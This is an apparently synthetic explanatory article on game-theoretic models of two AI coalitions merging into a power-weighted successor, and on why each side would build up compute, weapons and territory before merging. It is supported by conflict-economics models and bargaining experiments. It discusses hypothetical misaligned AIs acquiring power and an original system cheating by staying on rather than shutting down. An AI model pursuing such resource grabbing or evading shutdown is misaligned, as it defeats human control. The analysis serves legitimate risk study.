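# Resource grabbing before a merger between AI coalitions

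## Merging AI systems and dividing influence by relative power

Some writers expect that two very powerful AI systems with conflicting goals would merge instead of fighting. The two sides would hand their resources to a jointly built successor that serves both sets of goals. These writers mostly assume that the stronger side's goals would count for more in the successor. If so, each side may have a reason to strengthen itself before the merger by acquiring computing hardware, territory, weapons or new capabilities.

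No AI systems have merged in this way, and the coalitions that now compete over advanced AI are companies and states. The fictional scenario *what happens when superhuman ais compete for control*, written in 2026 with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts from the several companies then competing for the lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that an essay from the same year called on the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The governments and firms that signed such a deal would remain separate afterwards. The case for mergers between AI systems rests on theory and on comparisons with human bargaining, especially under the threat of war.

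### Goals as utility functions

Theorists usually describe an AI system's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. A system that maximises expected utility takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of an outcome worth 100 or an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 50, so the system would choose a certain outcome worth 60 over that gamble.

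Developers train today's AI systems as neural networks and do not write a utility function into them. It is an open question whether more advanced systems will have goals consistent enough for a utility function to describe. The argument for merging is clearest if they do. If they don't, two systems could still negotiate over a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, but it is harder to say exactly what they would be agreeing to.

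In a contest between AI coalitions, the aligned side consists of AI systems that pursue what humans want, together with any people who back them. The misaligned side pursues other goals. The standard example of a misaligned system is the paperclip maximiser, whose utility function counts only paperclips. It can be dangerous without hating anyone, because people take up matter and energy that could become paperclips.

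Write U_A for the aligned side's utility function and U_M for the misaligned side's. The successor that most writers have in mind would maximise a weighted sum of the two:

U_S = λ · U_A + (1 − λ) · U_M

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the successor serves the aligned side alone, and at 0 it makes paperclips.

This formula requires the sides to agree on a common scale first, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying every number in U_M by ten would not change the misaligned system's own choices, but it would make the successor care ten times as much about paperclips. Tomasik's essay on deals between rival value systems, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, creates a common scale by setting total defeat at 0 and total victory at 100.

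λ is also not the same as a share of the resources. Suppose each side values resources linearly, so that the last galaxy is worth as much to it as the first, and neither has any use for what the other makes. A successor with λ at 0.6 then gains more from each unit it devotes to the aligned side than from one it devotes to the other, so it gives the aligned side everything. If each side's utility instead rises with the logarithm of its share, the same λ produces a split of exactly 60 to 40. The builders could also specify the shares directly or draw lots. Discussions of merging mostly omit these distinctions and refer to percentages of influence. The merger weight is such a percentage, the share of influence one side's goals get in the successor, however the builders bring it about.

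### Where the idea comes from

Wei Dai made an early version of the argument in *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to the SL4 mailing list. Dai began with two corporations that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts, and of opportunities missed because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation pursue their own goals.

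Dai thought merging might be much the more attractive option for two AI systems facing the same choice. They could build a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to check only once, during construction, that their successor will optimise the agreed function, whereas a corporation has to watch its managers for as long as it exists. Dai also supposed that this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If the two systems disagree about facts as well as goals, the successor would also combine their prior probabilities.

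Dai concluded from this that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Systems that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might achieve most of the same result by all adopting a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process could stall when only two blocs remain, since there would be no third party to verify it. Dai offered the argument tentatively, and noted that it seems to treat intelligence as optimising for fixed goals, an assumption Dai had argued against elsewhere.

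How would two systems that distrust each other carry out a merger? A commenter under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a procedure:

1. The two systems bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues the combined goals.

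Neither side has to trust the other, because the process is supposed to remove any benefit from cheating. The commenter wanted a design in which any deviation by one side helps the other. One way to do this would be to program the successor to serve only one parent if the other withholds its resources.

A sceptic in the thread objected to the last step, in which both originals have to shut down at the same moment, because either could cheat by staying on. The sceptic, who had some business experience, added that almost every deal includes some cheating and that it takes a new form each time. The proposer answered that an AI could devise a very secure process, so people need not design one. The proposer may be right, but this answer assumes the ability in dispute, and nobody in the thread spelled out a protocol.

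The scenario about superhuman AIs competing for control describes a looser arrangement. Two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, form a new entity made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, which the story compares to a corporate merger. The originals live on inside it, where each can notice if the other defects. Two human-run AI companies also merge in the story, and the smaller company's shareholders receive 40 percent of the new firm, a stake that is roughly the corporate equivalent of a merger weight.

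Merging values is also called a values handshake. The Alignment Forum's entry on *values handshakes* takes its account from Scott Alexander's blog post "The Hour I First Believed". The post is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and its larger subject is cooperation across many universes. Alexander published it on April 1, which left room for plausible deniability, according to Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*.

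In Alexander's story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, each has good reasons not to fight. It might lose and disappear. Arming for war uses up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could defeat it. The loser might cause vast destruction before it is beaten, in the extreme case destroying the universe. And if both can predict who would win and how, there is little point in fighting the war.

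So they merge into a single successor. If both sides agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60 percent, the successor pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander prefers this to a treaty that cuts the universe in half. The successor can put each resource to its best use without further trading, and it presents a united front to outsiders.

### Why the weights would follow power

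Alexander ties each side's share to its strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever", but doesn't derive the rule. The reasoning behind it depends on the threat point, which is what each side would get if bargaining failed, since neither side has a reason to accept less than that. Writers who discuss mergers generally assume that two AI systems with no court above them would go to war if bargaining failed. The threat point therefore depends on relative power, which is a side's strength compared with its rival's, usually measured by its chance of winning that war.

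The same reasoning explains why an aligned side might consider a deal with a paperclip maximiser. The LessWrong commenter thought people should switch it off if they could do so without losing any resources. But if a war would destroy resources worth X, the commenter thought it better to merge and use X/2 to make paperclips.

The political scientist James Fearon worked out the general case for states in 1995. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a costly lottery over a stake worth 1 in total. Put in terms of the two AI coalitions, the aligned side wins everything with probability p and pays a cost c_A for fighting, so war is worth p − c_A to it. The misaligned side wins with probability 1 − p and pays c_M, so war is worth 1 − p − c_M to it. A peaceful deal that gives the aligned side a share x, and its rival the rest, is better than war for both whenever

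p − c_A < x < p + c_M

The width of this range is c_A + c_M, the combined cost of the war that the two sides avoid, so the range contains deals as long as that cost is positive.

In Fearon's example, two parties can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each of them, so in whole dollars, both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Even though they are equally powerful, one can reasonably get more than twice as much as the other. If the first party's chance of winning rises to 80 percent and the costs stay the same, fighting is worth $60 to that party and nothing to its rival, so the acceptable deals give the first party between $60 and $100. Relative power therefore affects the range of acceptable deals but doesn't determine which deal within that range the parties reach.

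Fearon's result only sets limits on the bargain, though Tomasik credits him with the stronger claim that each side's share would roughly equal its probability of winning. Choosing a deal within those limits requires a further rule. The table shows three such rules applied to a stake of 100 when the aligned side has a 60 percent chance of winning. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Aligned side's share | War costs each side 15 | War costs the aligned side 5 and the misaligned side 25 |
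|---|---|---|
| Range that both prefer to war | 45 to 75 | 55 to 85 |
| Split by chance of winning | 60 | 60 |
| Equal gains over war | 60 | 70 |
| Equal halves | 50 | 50 (the aligned side would rather fight) |

Dividing influence by relative power gives the same result as splitting the gains from avoiding war equally, but only when war would hurt both sides equally. This overlap may be why the two are easy to confuse. An equal split of influence is stable only if power is fairly even or war would be very harmful.

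The second rule is a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their threat points. Tomasik applies it to a more complex case, in which two ideologies race to control the first human-level AI. Deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, have an 80 percent chance of winning, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild, have a 20 percent chance. The ecologists care more about some species than others, so the welfarists can get much of what they want with little loss to the ecologists. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists' utility is u, the ecologists can still have a utility of 100 − u²/100. The Nash solution then gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both do better than their odds, the welfarists by 14 points and the ecologists by 8.

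Other kinds of leverage can also shift the shares. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, so weighting their values by power gives two thirds of the resources to paperclips and one third to staples. If somebody finds a staple design that can hold paperclips, the staple maximiser can offer to use it in return for more than a third of the resources, and the paperclip maximiser may still end up with more paperclips than before.

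The range of deals also depends on three assumptions that Fearon states. First, there has to be one true probability of victory, and if both sides are too optimistic about it, they may fail to see the range. Second, the stake has to be divisible, which seems a safe enough assumption for matter and energy. Third, neither side can be risk-seeking. Tomasik gives the example of a risk-seeking agent that values a single giant happy brain by the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, half of it is worth M²/4 to this agent, but an even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, so the agent would reject an equal split and gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

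Splitting by power is therefore one of several possible conventions. It is a natural one to expect because it is simple and, when fighting causes losses and Fearon's assumptions hold, it always falls within the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting. Tomasik is unhappy that shares would depend on power rather than on an equal say for everyone, but sees no alternative. The other rules only partly avoid this problem. A side that raises its chance of winning also raises its share under equal gains, and a promise of equal halves lasts only while neither side would do better by fighting.

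Alexander counted military build-up among the wastes that a merger avoids, but this holds only if the two sides merge before arming. A participant in the LessWrong thread predicted an arms race, and the proponent of merging replied that the systems would merge before one began. But if each side's influence in the merged system depends on its power, both may have reason to delay merging until they have acquired as much power as they can.

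## Why a split by power rewards building up first

Economists who study conflict have modeled this incentive for states that arm before they negotiate and litigants who pay lawyers before they settle. Their model fits a merger between AI coalitions with little change. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) gives a simple version in which two sides simultaneously choose how much to spend on arms and cannot make an enforceable agreement about that spending. Each side then decides whether to fight or negotiate, and they fight if either one wants to. If both negotiate, they divide the prize by a rule that both expected from the start.

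In a merger, "arms" are the build-up, which is everything a side spends resources to acquire beforehand to raise its merger weight. The prize is the stake that the merger divides. Nobody has tested the model on AI systems, so its results are theoretical. They also assume that both sides calculate their interests correctly.

### The model

Let e_A be the aligned side's spending on build-up and e_M the misaligned side's. Skaperdas assumes that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total spending, so a side that spends 30 against its rival's 20 would win with a probability of 60 percent. The aligned side's share of the stake is then

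w · e_A / (e_A + e_M) + (1 − w)/2

and the misaligned side gets the rest. The power weight, w, measures how far this division rule follows power. At w = 1 the shares equal the two sides' chances of winning, and at w = 0 each side gets half regardless of power. At w = 0.5, a side with a 60 percent chance of winning gets 55 percent of the stake.

The power weight, w, can also represent uncertainty about which rule will apply. If both sides are risk-neutral and think a split by power is as likely as an equal split, they will spend as if w were 0.5. The incentive to build up first therefore exists even if nobody has announced a split by power.

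Suppose the stake is 100, w = 1, and each side plans to spend 10. Each would get 50 and net 40. If the aligned side planned to spend 20 instead, two thirds of the total, it would get about 67 and net about 47. The misaligned side has the same reason to plan to spend more. The escalation stops when each side plans to spend 25. At that point, spending another 10 would gain the aligned side only about 8 more of the stake, and spending 10 less would lose it 12.5.

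In general, one more unit of spending by the aligned side adds w · e_M / (e_A + e_M)² to its share. It pays to keep spending until that addition, multiplied by the stake T, has fallen to the one unit it costs. The two sides face the same problem and spend the same amount e, so the condition becomes wT/(4e) = 1. Each side therefore spends

e = wT/4

and is left with T/2 − wT/4, or (2 − w)T/4. With a stake of 100:

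| Power weight (w) | Each side spends | Both together spend | Each side's share of the stake | Each side nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Both sides get half of the stake in every row because their build-ups cancel out. Under a strict split by power, they lose half of the stake to the build-up. Neither can avoid this by holding back alone, because its rival would then take a larger share.

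More contenders make the problem worse. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012) point out in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* that total arming rises with the number of parties even if the prize stays the same. With w = 1 and a stake of 100, the same formula gives total spending of 50 for two sides and 75 for four.

The model counts all build-up as a loss, which suits weapons better than computing hardware, because a successor could keep using its parents' data centres. For resources like these, the loss is only the part of the build-up that a side without a rival would not have done, or would have done later and more cheaply.

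### Expecting a merger and expecting a war

Suppose the two sides expect to fight, and war would leave the winner only a fraction f of the stake. Each side then competes for fT instead of T, and by the same reasoning spends fT/4. Its expected winnings are fT/2, so its expected net gain is fT/4.

If war would destroy 40 percent of a stake of 100, two sides preparing for war each spend 15 on arms and expect to net 15. If they instead prepare for a merger that divides the stake strictly by power, each spends 25 and nets 25. They build up more for the merger because each extra percentage point of relative power gains a side 1 unit of the intact stake, compared with an expected 0.6 units of what survives a war. Both sides still do better by merging, since the build-up uses up 50 in total, while they would lose 70 in a war, including 30 spent on arms and 40 destroyed.

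So expecting a peaceful merger does not by itself restrain a build-up, and it makes the build-up larger whenever w is greater than f. This comparison with war depends on what the model assumes the sides give up to arm, though. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), describes a variant in which the sides contest goods they have produced together, and everything they put into arms reduces those goods. War destroys part of whatever they produced, so it lowers the value of the output a side gives up by arming in the same proportion as it lowers the prize. If each side starts with 100 units of resources, each puts 50 into arms whether it expects a war or a split by power. In both versions of the model, a rule that puts less weight on power leads to less build-up.

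Under standard bargaining theory, two rational sides in Skaperdas's model should expect w = f, where f is the fraction of the stake that would survive a war. Suppose that war would leave 70 percent of a stake of 100, and the aligned side would have a 60 percent chance of winning it. The threat points, or what each side could expect from war, are 42 for the aligned side and 28 for the misaligned side. A deal saves the remaining 30, which two equally skilled bargainers split equally, so the aligned side gets 57 and the misaligned side gets 43. In general, the aligned side's share is f times its chance of winning plus (1 − f)/2, which is the division rule above with w = f.

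Every bargaining solution that treats the two sides alike, including Nash's, gives this result because both sides in the model value the stake linearly. Skaperdas considers it the best-justified rule theoretically. Under this rule, more destructive wars weaken the incentive to build up. If war would leave 70 percent of a stake of 100, each side spends 17.5 before bargaining, compared with 5 if war would leave only 20 percent. A strict split by power, which most writers on AI mergers assume, therefore predicts more waste than bargaining theory does.

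This reassurance applies only to wars that destroy the stake. If war would instead take a fixed amount from each side whatever the outcome, splitting the gains equally still moves the shares one for one with relative power, so w is 1 however terrible the war would be. The incentive to build up is stronger if the loser alone would lose an additional amount C. The same algebra then gives w = 1 + C/T, so with a stake of 100 and a C of 20, each side spends 30. An aligned side may be in this position if it expects defeat to kill people as well as take away its share of future resources. Skaperdas uses a loss that falls only on the loser to explain why both sides prefer settling to fighting, but calculates arming only for wars that destroy a fixed proportion of the prize.

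### Step 1: adding decisiveness

So far, a side with 60 percent of the total spending has had a 60 percent chance of winning. In practice a small lead might count for more or less than that. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use a more general formula, in which the aligned side wins with probability

e_A^m / (e_A^m + e_M^m)

where m is the decisiveness of the conflict. A 60–40 lead in spending gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 0.5, and a 69 percent chance when m is 2. One way to interpret m is as the reverse of noise: the less luck matters, the higher m is.

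Each side now spends wmT/4 in equilibrium. With a stake of 100 and w = 1, doubling m from 0.5 to 1 doubles each side's spending from 12.5 to 25. At m = 2, each side spends 50, and together they use up the entire stake.

The formula stops working when m is greater than 2. A side that spends nothing against an armed rival still gets (1 − w)T/2, half of the part of the stake that doesn't depend on power. At these values of m, spending wmT/4 leaves it with less than that, so it would do better to give up. But its rival would then cut its own spending to almost nothing, which would make competing worthwhile again, so no fixed pair of spending levels is stable. Garfinkel and Skaperdas keep to values of m up to 1 for technical reasons, but the formula holds up to 2.

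No one knows how decisive a war between AI coalitions would be. m could be high if a slightly more capable system can reliably outplan its rival, or low if the outcome depends on surprise or on who finds a weakness first. Human wars offer little guidance on the number, because in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victory. The formula is also a modeling choice. Some models make the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of the ratio, and several of these have no stable pair of spending levels.

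### Step 2: making the merger permanent

States usually bargain over a border or a year's fishing rights, and expect to bargain again. A merger happens once, and the successor controls everything both sides had for as long as it lasts. The two sides are therefore bargaining over the whole future, discounted to its present value.

Let T now be the value that the combined resources yield in each period, and let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received a period from now. The total stake is T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Each side's spending becomes

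wmT / (4(1 − δ))

Skaperdas derives an expression of this form for a war that settles ownership forever, and a permanent merger has the same effect on the stake. With T = 100, δ = 0.95 and both w and m at 1, the stake is 2,000 and each side would want to spend 500, five times what the combined resources yield in one period. With δ = 0.99 the figure is 2,500, or 25 periods' worth. (Two sides that stayed separate and renegotiated every period would have to pay for arms every time, which can make war look cheap by comparison.)

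A side can't spend that much if it starts with less. Skaperdas sets this problem aside by assuming that each side has enough to spend what it wants, but the limit may matter a great deal for AI coalitions. Suppose that each side has only 60 to spend and the stake is 2,000. Both spend all 60 when w is 1, and they would still do so if w fell to 0.5, because each would then want to spend 250. They would begin to hold back only if w fell below 0.12. If the future is worth vastly more than the resources the sides control today, a modest discount on power may not change their behaviour at all.

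Each side builds up until the cost of one more unit equals the resulting rise in its share multiplied by the stake. Its average share doesn't enter the calculation. If the part of the stake divided without regard to power were split 70–30 instead of 50–50, one side would end up richer, but both would spend exactly as much as before. A generous rule can therefore produce a ruinous build-up if shares respond sharply to power, and a harsh rule can produce none if shares don't depend on power.

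### Which bargaining rules draw the least build-up

The standard bargaining solutions all give w = f in Skaperdas's model because both sides value resources linearly. When each additional unit is worth less than the last, the solutions give different shares. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three of these solutions in a model where two sides contest land. Each side divides its labour between making guns and producing goods on the land, and extra land brings diminishing returns.

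A side's threat payoff, or threat point, is what it would get from war. Its ideal payoff is the most it could get from a deal that leaves its rival no worse off than war would. The split-the-surplus solution gives both sides equal gains over war. The equal-sacrifice solution leaves both sides short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same proportion of its largest possible gain over war.

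A made-up example shows how differently these rules respond to power. The stake is 100, war destroys nothing, and each side's payoff is the square root of the amount it receives. At even odds, each side's expected payoff from war is half of √100, or 5, and every rule in the table gives each side 50. The table shows what happens when the aligned side's chance of winning rises to 60 percent.

| Division rule | Aligned side's new share |
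|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64 |
| Nash (largest product of the two gains) | 61 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61 |
| Strict split by power | 60 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58 |
| Fixed equal halves | 50 |

A side would gain the most from arming if the sides split the surplus, because its share would then depend even more on its power than under a strict split by power.

Anbarci and colleagues prove that two identical sides arm most under split-the-surplus, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. The sides arm equally and each gets half of the land under all three solutions, so both are best off under equal sacrifice, where they arm least.

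The solutions reward arming differently because some use the threat payoffs more directly than others. Under split-the-surplus, a side that makes more guns raises its own threat payoff and lowers its rival's, and both changes directly shift the division in its favor. Under equal sacrifice, guns matter only through the ideal payoffs. A weaker rival will accept less land, which raises the stronger side's ideal payoff, but not by much, because a side that already has most of the land gains little from the last few acres. Kalai–Smorodinsky uses both kinds of payoff and falls in between. The paper has no proof of where Nash's solution ranks, but in its simulations Nash's solution behaved much like Kalai–Smorodinsky, as it does in the example.

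The ranking can fail if the sides are very different or the contested land matters little to them. The solutions then lead to different shares as well as different amounts of arming, and one side may prefer a wasteful rule that gives it more. In numerical tests with unequal sides, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice stopped being best for both only when the differences were substantial. Neither of the other two solutions was ever best for both.

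For AI systems, the larger limitation is that the ranking depends on diminishing returns. If both sides value resources linearly, choosing equal sacrifice over split-the-surplus changes nothing. To reduce the incentive to build up first, they would need a rule that depends less on threat points than any of these solutions does.

### When trade removes the incentive

Large gains from cooperation can stop the build-up altogether under some rules. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, model two identical countries that contest a resource such as land or oil. Each turns its share into a different product, and people in both countries benefit from having both. The countries can trade if they stay at peace, but not after a war. Trade is more valuable when the products are poor substitutes, meaning that their elasticity of substitution, σ, is low.

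When σ is below 2, a country prefers half of the resource with trade to all of it without trade. At σ = 1.5, the half is worth twice as much as the whole. Below 2, neither country wants to push its rival down to the smallest share it would accept, because a poorer rival has less to sell. Each country's ideal payoff no longer depends on military strength, and under equal sacrifice neither country arms. Under split-the-surplus, when σ is between 1.5 and 2, it is possible that neither country arms, but also that both do. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, however large the gains from trade.

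When σ is above 2, both countries arm under all three rules. At σ = 3, by the formulas, each country spends about 41 percent of its resources on arms under split-the-surplus and about 37 percent under Nash bargaining, compared with 50 percent if they expect war.

Two AI coalitions would meet the condition only if each could get more from half the resources plus the other's cooperation than from all the resources on its own. This is hard to achieve when they mainly want matter and energy for incompatible purposes. The paperclip-holding staples that Tomasik imagines are a gain from trade, but they would have to more than double the number of paperclips a given amount of metal could provide. The coalitions might meet the condition for a while if each had specialised skills that the other couldn't copy, but a permanent merger would probably outlast that advantage.

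### Why a stronger side might accept less weight on power

Two equal sides both gain from lowering w. A side that expects to be stronger has more to lose from lowering it, and whether it agrees depends partly on whether it has already spent the resources on its build-up.

Once the build-up is over, the stronger side compares its share with what it would expect to get from war. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the stake is 100. If war would leave 90 percent of the stake, fighting is worth 72, so the stronger side would reject an equal split of 50 but accept the 77 it gets with w = f. If war would leave only 60 percent, fighting is worth 48, and it would accept even an equal split.

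Before the build-up it also has to count the spending that a lower w would save. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a form of the contest in which one side has a built-in advantage, such as a defender's, and wins more often at equal spending. Putting that advantage into Skaperdas's model, with m = 1, a stake of 100 and a strict split by power, gives these results:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Each side spends | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets |
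|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 36 | 16 |
| 70% | 21 | 49 | 9 |
| 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 |

Under equal halves with no build-up, each side would net 50. The stronger side is therefore better off with an equal split unless its chance of winning is above about 71 percent. A side with a moderate lead loses more in the race than its lead is worth, but one with an overwhelming lead doesn't, partly because its rival has little reason to compete and the race uses few resources. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) also finds, in a related model with repeated bargaining, that arming for a settlement tends to be heaviest when the two countries are similar in size.

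Even two sides that both want w = 0 may be unable to keep it. If neither has any arms, one of them can make a few and seize everything. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas show that, between equal sides, unarmed halves are stable only if war would destroy at least half of the stake, so that a peaceful half is worth at least as much as a conquered whole. Otherwise w must be at least

1 − 2√(f(1 − f))

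or one side will do better by arming for war. If war would leave 80 percent of the stake, the lowest stable w is 0.2, and the two sides together spend 10 percent of the stake on build-up. If war would leave 90 percent, the lowest stable w is 0.4 and they spend 20 percent. Some build-up is then the price of keeping the merger more attractive than a surprise attack.

A richer side might also prefer to rule out a deal before anyone arms. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) models a war that does extra damage to whatever the winner seizes from the loser. The poorer side has more to seize from its rival, so this damage reduces its prize more, and it arms less for war than it would for a settlement. If the war isn't too destructive overall, the richer side can therefore come out ahead by committing to war. It has to commit before the build-up, because if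 both sides arm first and decide afterwards, they settle. The poorer side always prefers peace in this model and may give up some of its resources to keep it.

It is unclear how two coalitions would arrive at a low power weight. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas treat w as a norm and take no position on its origin, though they suggest it may come from a shared history of peace or from the example of others. They point to the period after the Second World War, when a fairly strong norm against changing borders by force arguably reduced both arming and wars between states. Two newly built AI systems would have no shared history of peace.

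## Evidence from experiments, fisheries and a cartel

No known experiment with people or AI systems has tested a merger that gives each side influence in proportion to its power. But economists have run laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers arm and then bargain. Outside the laboratory, some companies and fishing crews have known in advance that a future division would favour whoever had grown largest. Researchers have also begun to test language models in simple games of war and peace.

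### People who arm and then bargain

The experiment closest to a merger is in *The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues. They put 108 students at George Mason University in pairs, with a prize worth 100 experimental dollars per round. Each player bought between zero and five units of arms and then saw how many the other had bought. The pair then either split the prize in proportion to their arms or fought over it.

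If both players chose to split, each received a share of the prize equal to their share of the arms, and both paid for arms again each round. If either chose to fight, a computer drew the winner, with each player's chance equal to their share of the arms. The winner took what was left of the prize after the fight, in that round and every later one, and neither player paid for arms again. Each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

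| What a fight destroys per round | Price of a unit | Units predicted | Units bought | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for every unit either player bought | $10 | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| $10 for every unit either player bought | $30 | 1 | 1.99 | 55% |
| $10 in total | $10 | 5 | 3.85 | 72% |
| $10 in total | $30 | 3 | 2.65 | 70% |

Theory predicts that players settle in the first row and fight in the other three. Purchases in the first row are 50 percent above the predicted level but still consistent with equilibrium. If one player buys two or three units, the other earns the same from buying two or three, so three units each is an equilibrium too. The formula for a strict split by power gives $25 each, or two and a half units, which is between the two equilibria. Two players who bought three units each and settled would spend $60 of every $100 they divided.

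The last column counts individual choices, but one player was enough to start a fight, so between 37.5 and 75 percent of the pairs in the first row fought, although settling was better for both. The experimenters rounded losses in a match up to zero, which may have encouraged gambling. This rounding happened about 30 percent of the time when arms were expensive.

In treatments where more arms made fights more destructive, peace was more common when arms were cheap. Smith and colleagues suggest that heavier arming made fighting too destructive to be attractive, but players who bought more arms in those treatments were no less likely to fight. A simpler explanation is that cheap arms made peace less expensive, since players who settled had to keep paying for their arms.

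When the damage was fixed, better-armed players did fight slightly more often. The estimated effect of one extra unit on the probability of fighting was under 2 percentage points, and it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper puts the effect at nearly 50 percent, but that figure comes from misreading a raw regression coefficient.

After a merger, neither side would have a rival to stay armed against, so each would need to build up only once. If the players in this experiment had paid for arms only once, settling would have been more profitable than fighting in all four treatments. But each player would then have been buying a share of the whole match's expected value, about $400, for the price of one round's arms. At $10 a unit, both would have wanted all five units. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often two sides would fight instead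 of merging, and understates how much they would spend beforehand.

### Why players chose to fight

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the reason to fight was also that staying armed used up points every round. Each player had to give up a fixed 30 points per round for arms, and settling always split 100 points equally. A fight destroyed 30 points in the first round, but after that the winner received 100 points per round and no longer gave up any for arms.

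The researchers varied the chance that the match would continue. The last column of the table shows what settling would have been worth if the players had paid the fee only once, as two merged sides would.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Pairs that settled | Settling, if the fee were paid once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 51% | 20 |
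| 50% | 40 | 55 | 13% | 70 |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 8% | 170 |

As McBride and Skaperdas predicted, players fought more when the future mattered more. A long future usually helps people cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. In this experiment, though, the loser of a fight was out of the match and couldn't punish anyone, and each further round of peace cost both players another fee.

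A merger shares the first feature but not the second. With a single fee, settling would have been worth 15 points more than fighting, however long the match lasted. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect AI coalitions that care about the distant future to choose war over a merger, but more reason to expect them to choose it over a permanent armed truce.

The single-round matches are more worrying for a merger. Settling was worth four times as much as fighting, and winning brought no later advantage, yet almost half of the pairs fought. Players chose to fight only 27 percent of the time, but again one player's choice was enough to make both fight.

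### Whether shares follow strength

In both these experiments, the researchers fixed how a peaceful pair would divide the prize. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let some players bargain over the division. Their main experiment had 288 participants in Munich, who played 30 rounds with changing partners for a prize of 549 points.

The researchers made fighting cheaper for one player in each pair, so players did not buy their strength before bargaining. In nearly equal pairs, a unit of effort in a fight cost one player 4 points and the other 5, which in theory gives the stronger player a 56 percent chance of winning. In unequal pairs, the costs were 2 and 7 points, which raises that chance to 78 percent.

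Some pairs of players saw a proposed split that matched these chances, and they fought if either player rejected it. In other pairs, each player named the amount they wanted, and they fought if the two demands added up to more than the prize.

| How the players bargained | Nearly equal pairs that fought | Unequal pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a proposed split by power | 34% | 36% |
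| Name their own demands | 27% | 53% |

A large difference in strength made it harder for players to find a split of their own, but not to accept a ready-made split by power. Nearly equal pairs could settle on equal halves, and did so in almost half of all cases. For unequal pairs, half of the prize was less than the stronger player could expect from a fight. Showing these pairs the split by power as a suggestion barely helped, and 51 percent still fought.

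When unequal pairs did agree, the stronger player took an average of 312 points and the weaker one 178. The stronger player's share was 64 percent of the total, compared with its 78 percent chance of winning. Under the division rule for mergers, that split corresponds to a power weight of about 0.5. When nearly equal pairs agreed, the two players took almost identical amounts, so their power weight was close to zero. Bargaining theory predicts a power weight of 1 for both kinds of pair, because a fight should cost the two players the same amount.

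So a small lead earned these players nothing, and a large lead earned them about half of what a strict split by power would give. If AI coalitions bargained the same way, they would have less reason to build up than most writers on mergers assume. But the estimate for unequal pairs is rough because it leaves out the majority of those pairs, which fought. The players may also have favored equal splits out of a sense of fairness that AI systems might not share.

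Proposed splits were more likely to fail when they were out of line with the players' strength in either direction, so players did not simply favour equality. When Herbst and colleagues offered nearly equal pairs an even split, the stronger player rejected it 35 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when offered its 56 percent share. In unequal pairs, 45 percent of stronger players rejected a 56–44 split that understated their advantage.

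Weaker players often rejected even the split by power. In unequal pairs they turned down 122 points about a third of the time, although in theory a fight was worth only 27 points to them. A fight was their only chance of finishing ahead of the other player, and the researchers think this mattered to some of them. Their rejections fell to about 20 percent in later rounds, so inexperience probably explains some of them.

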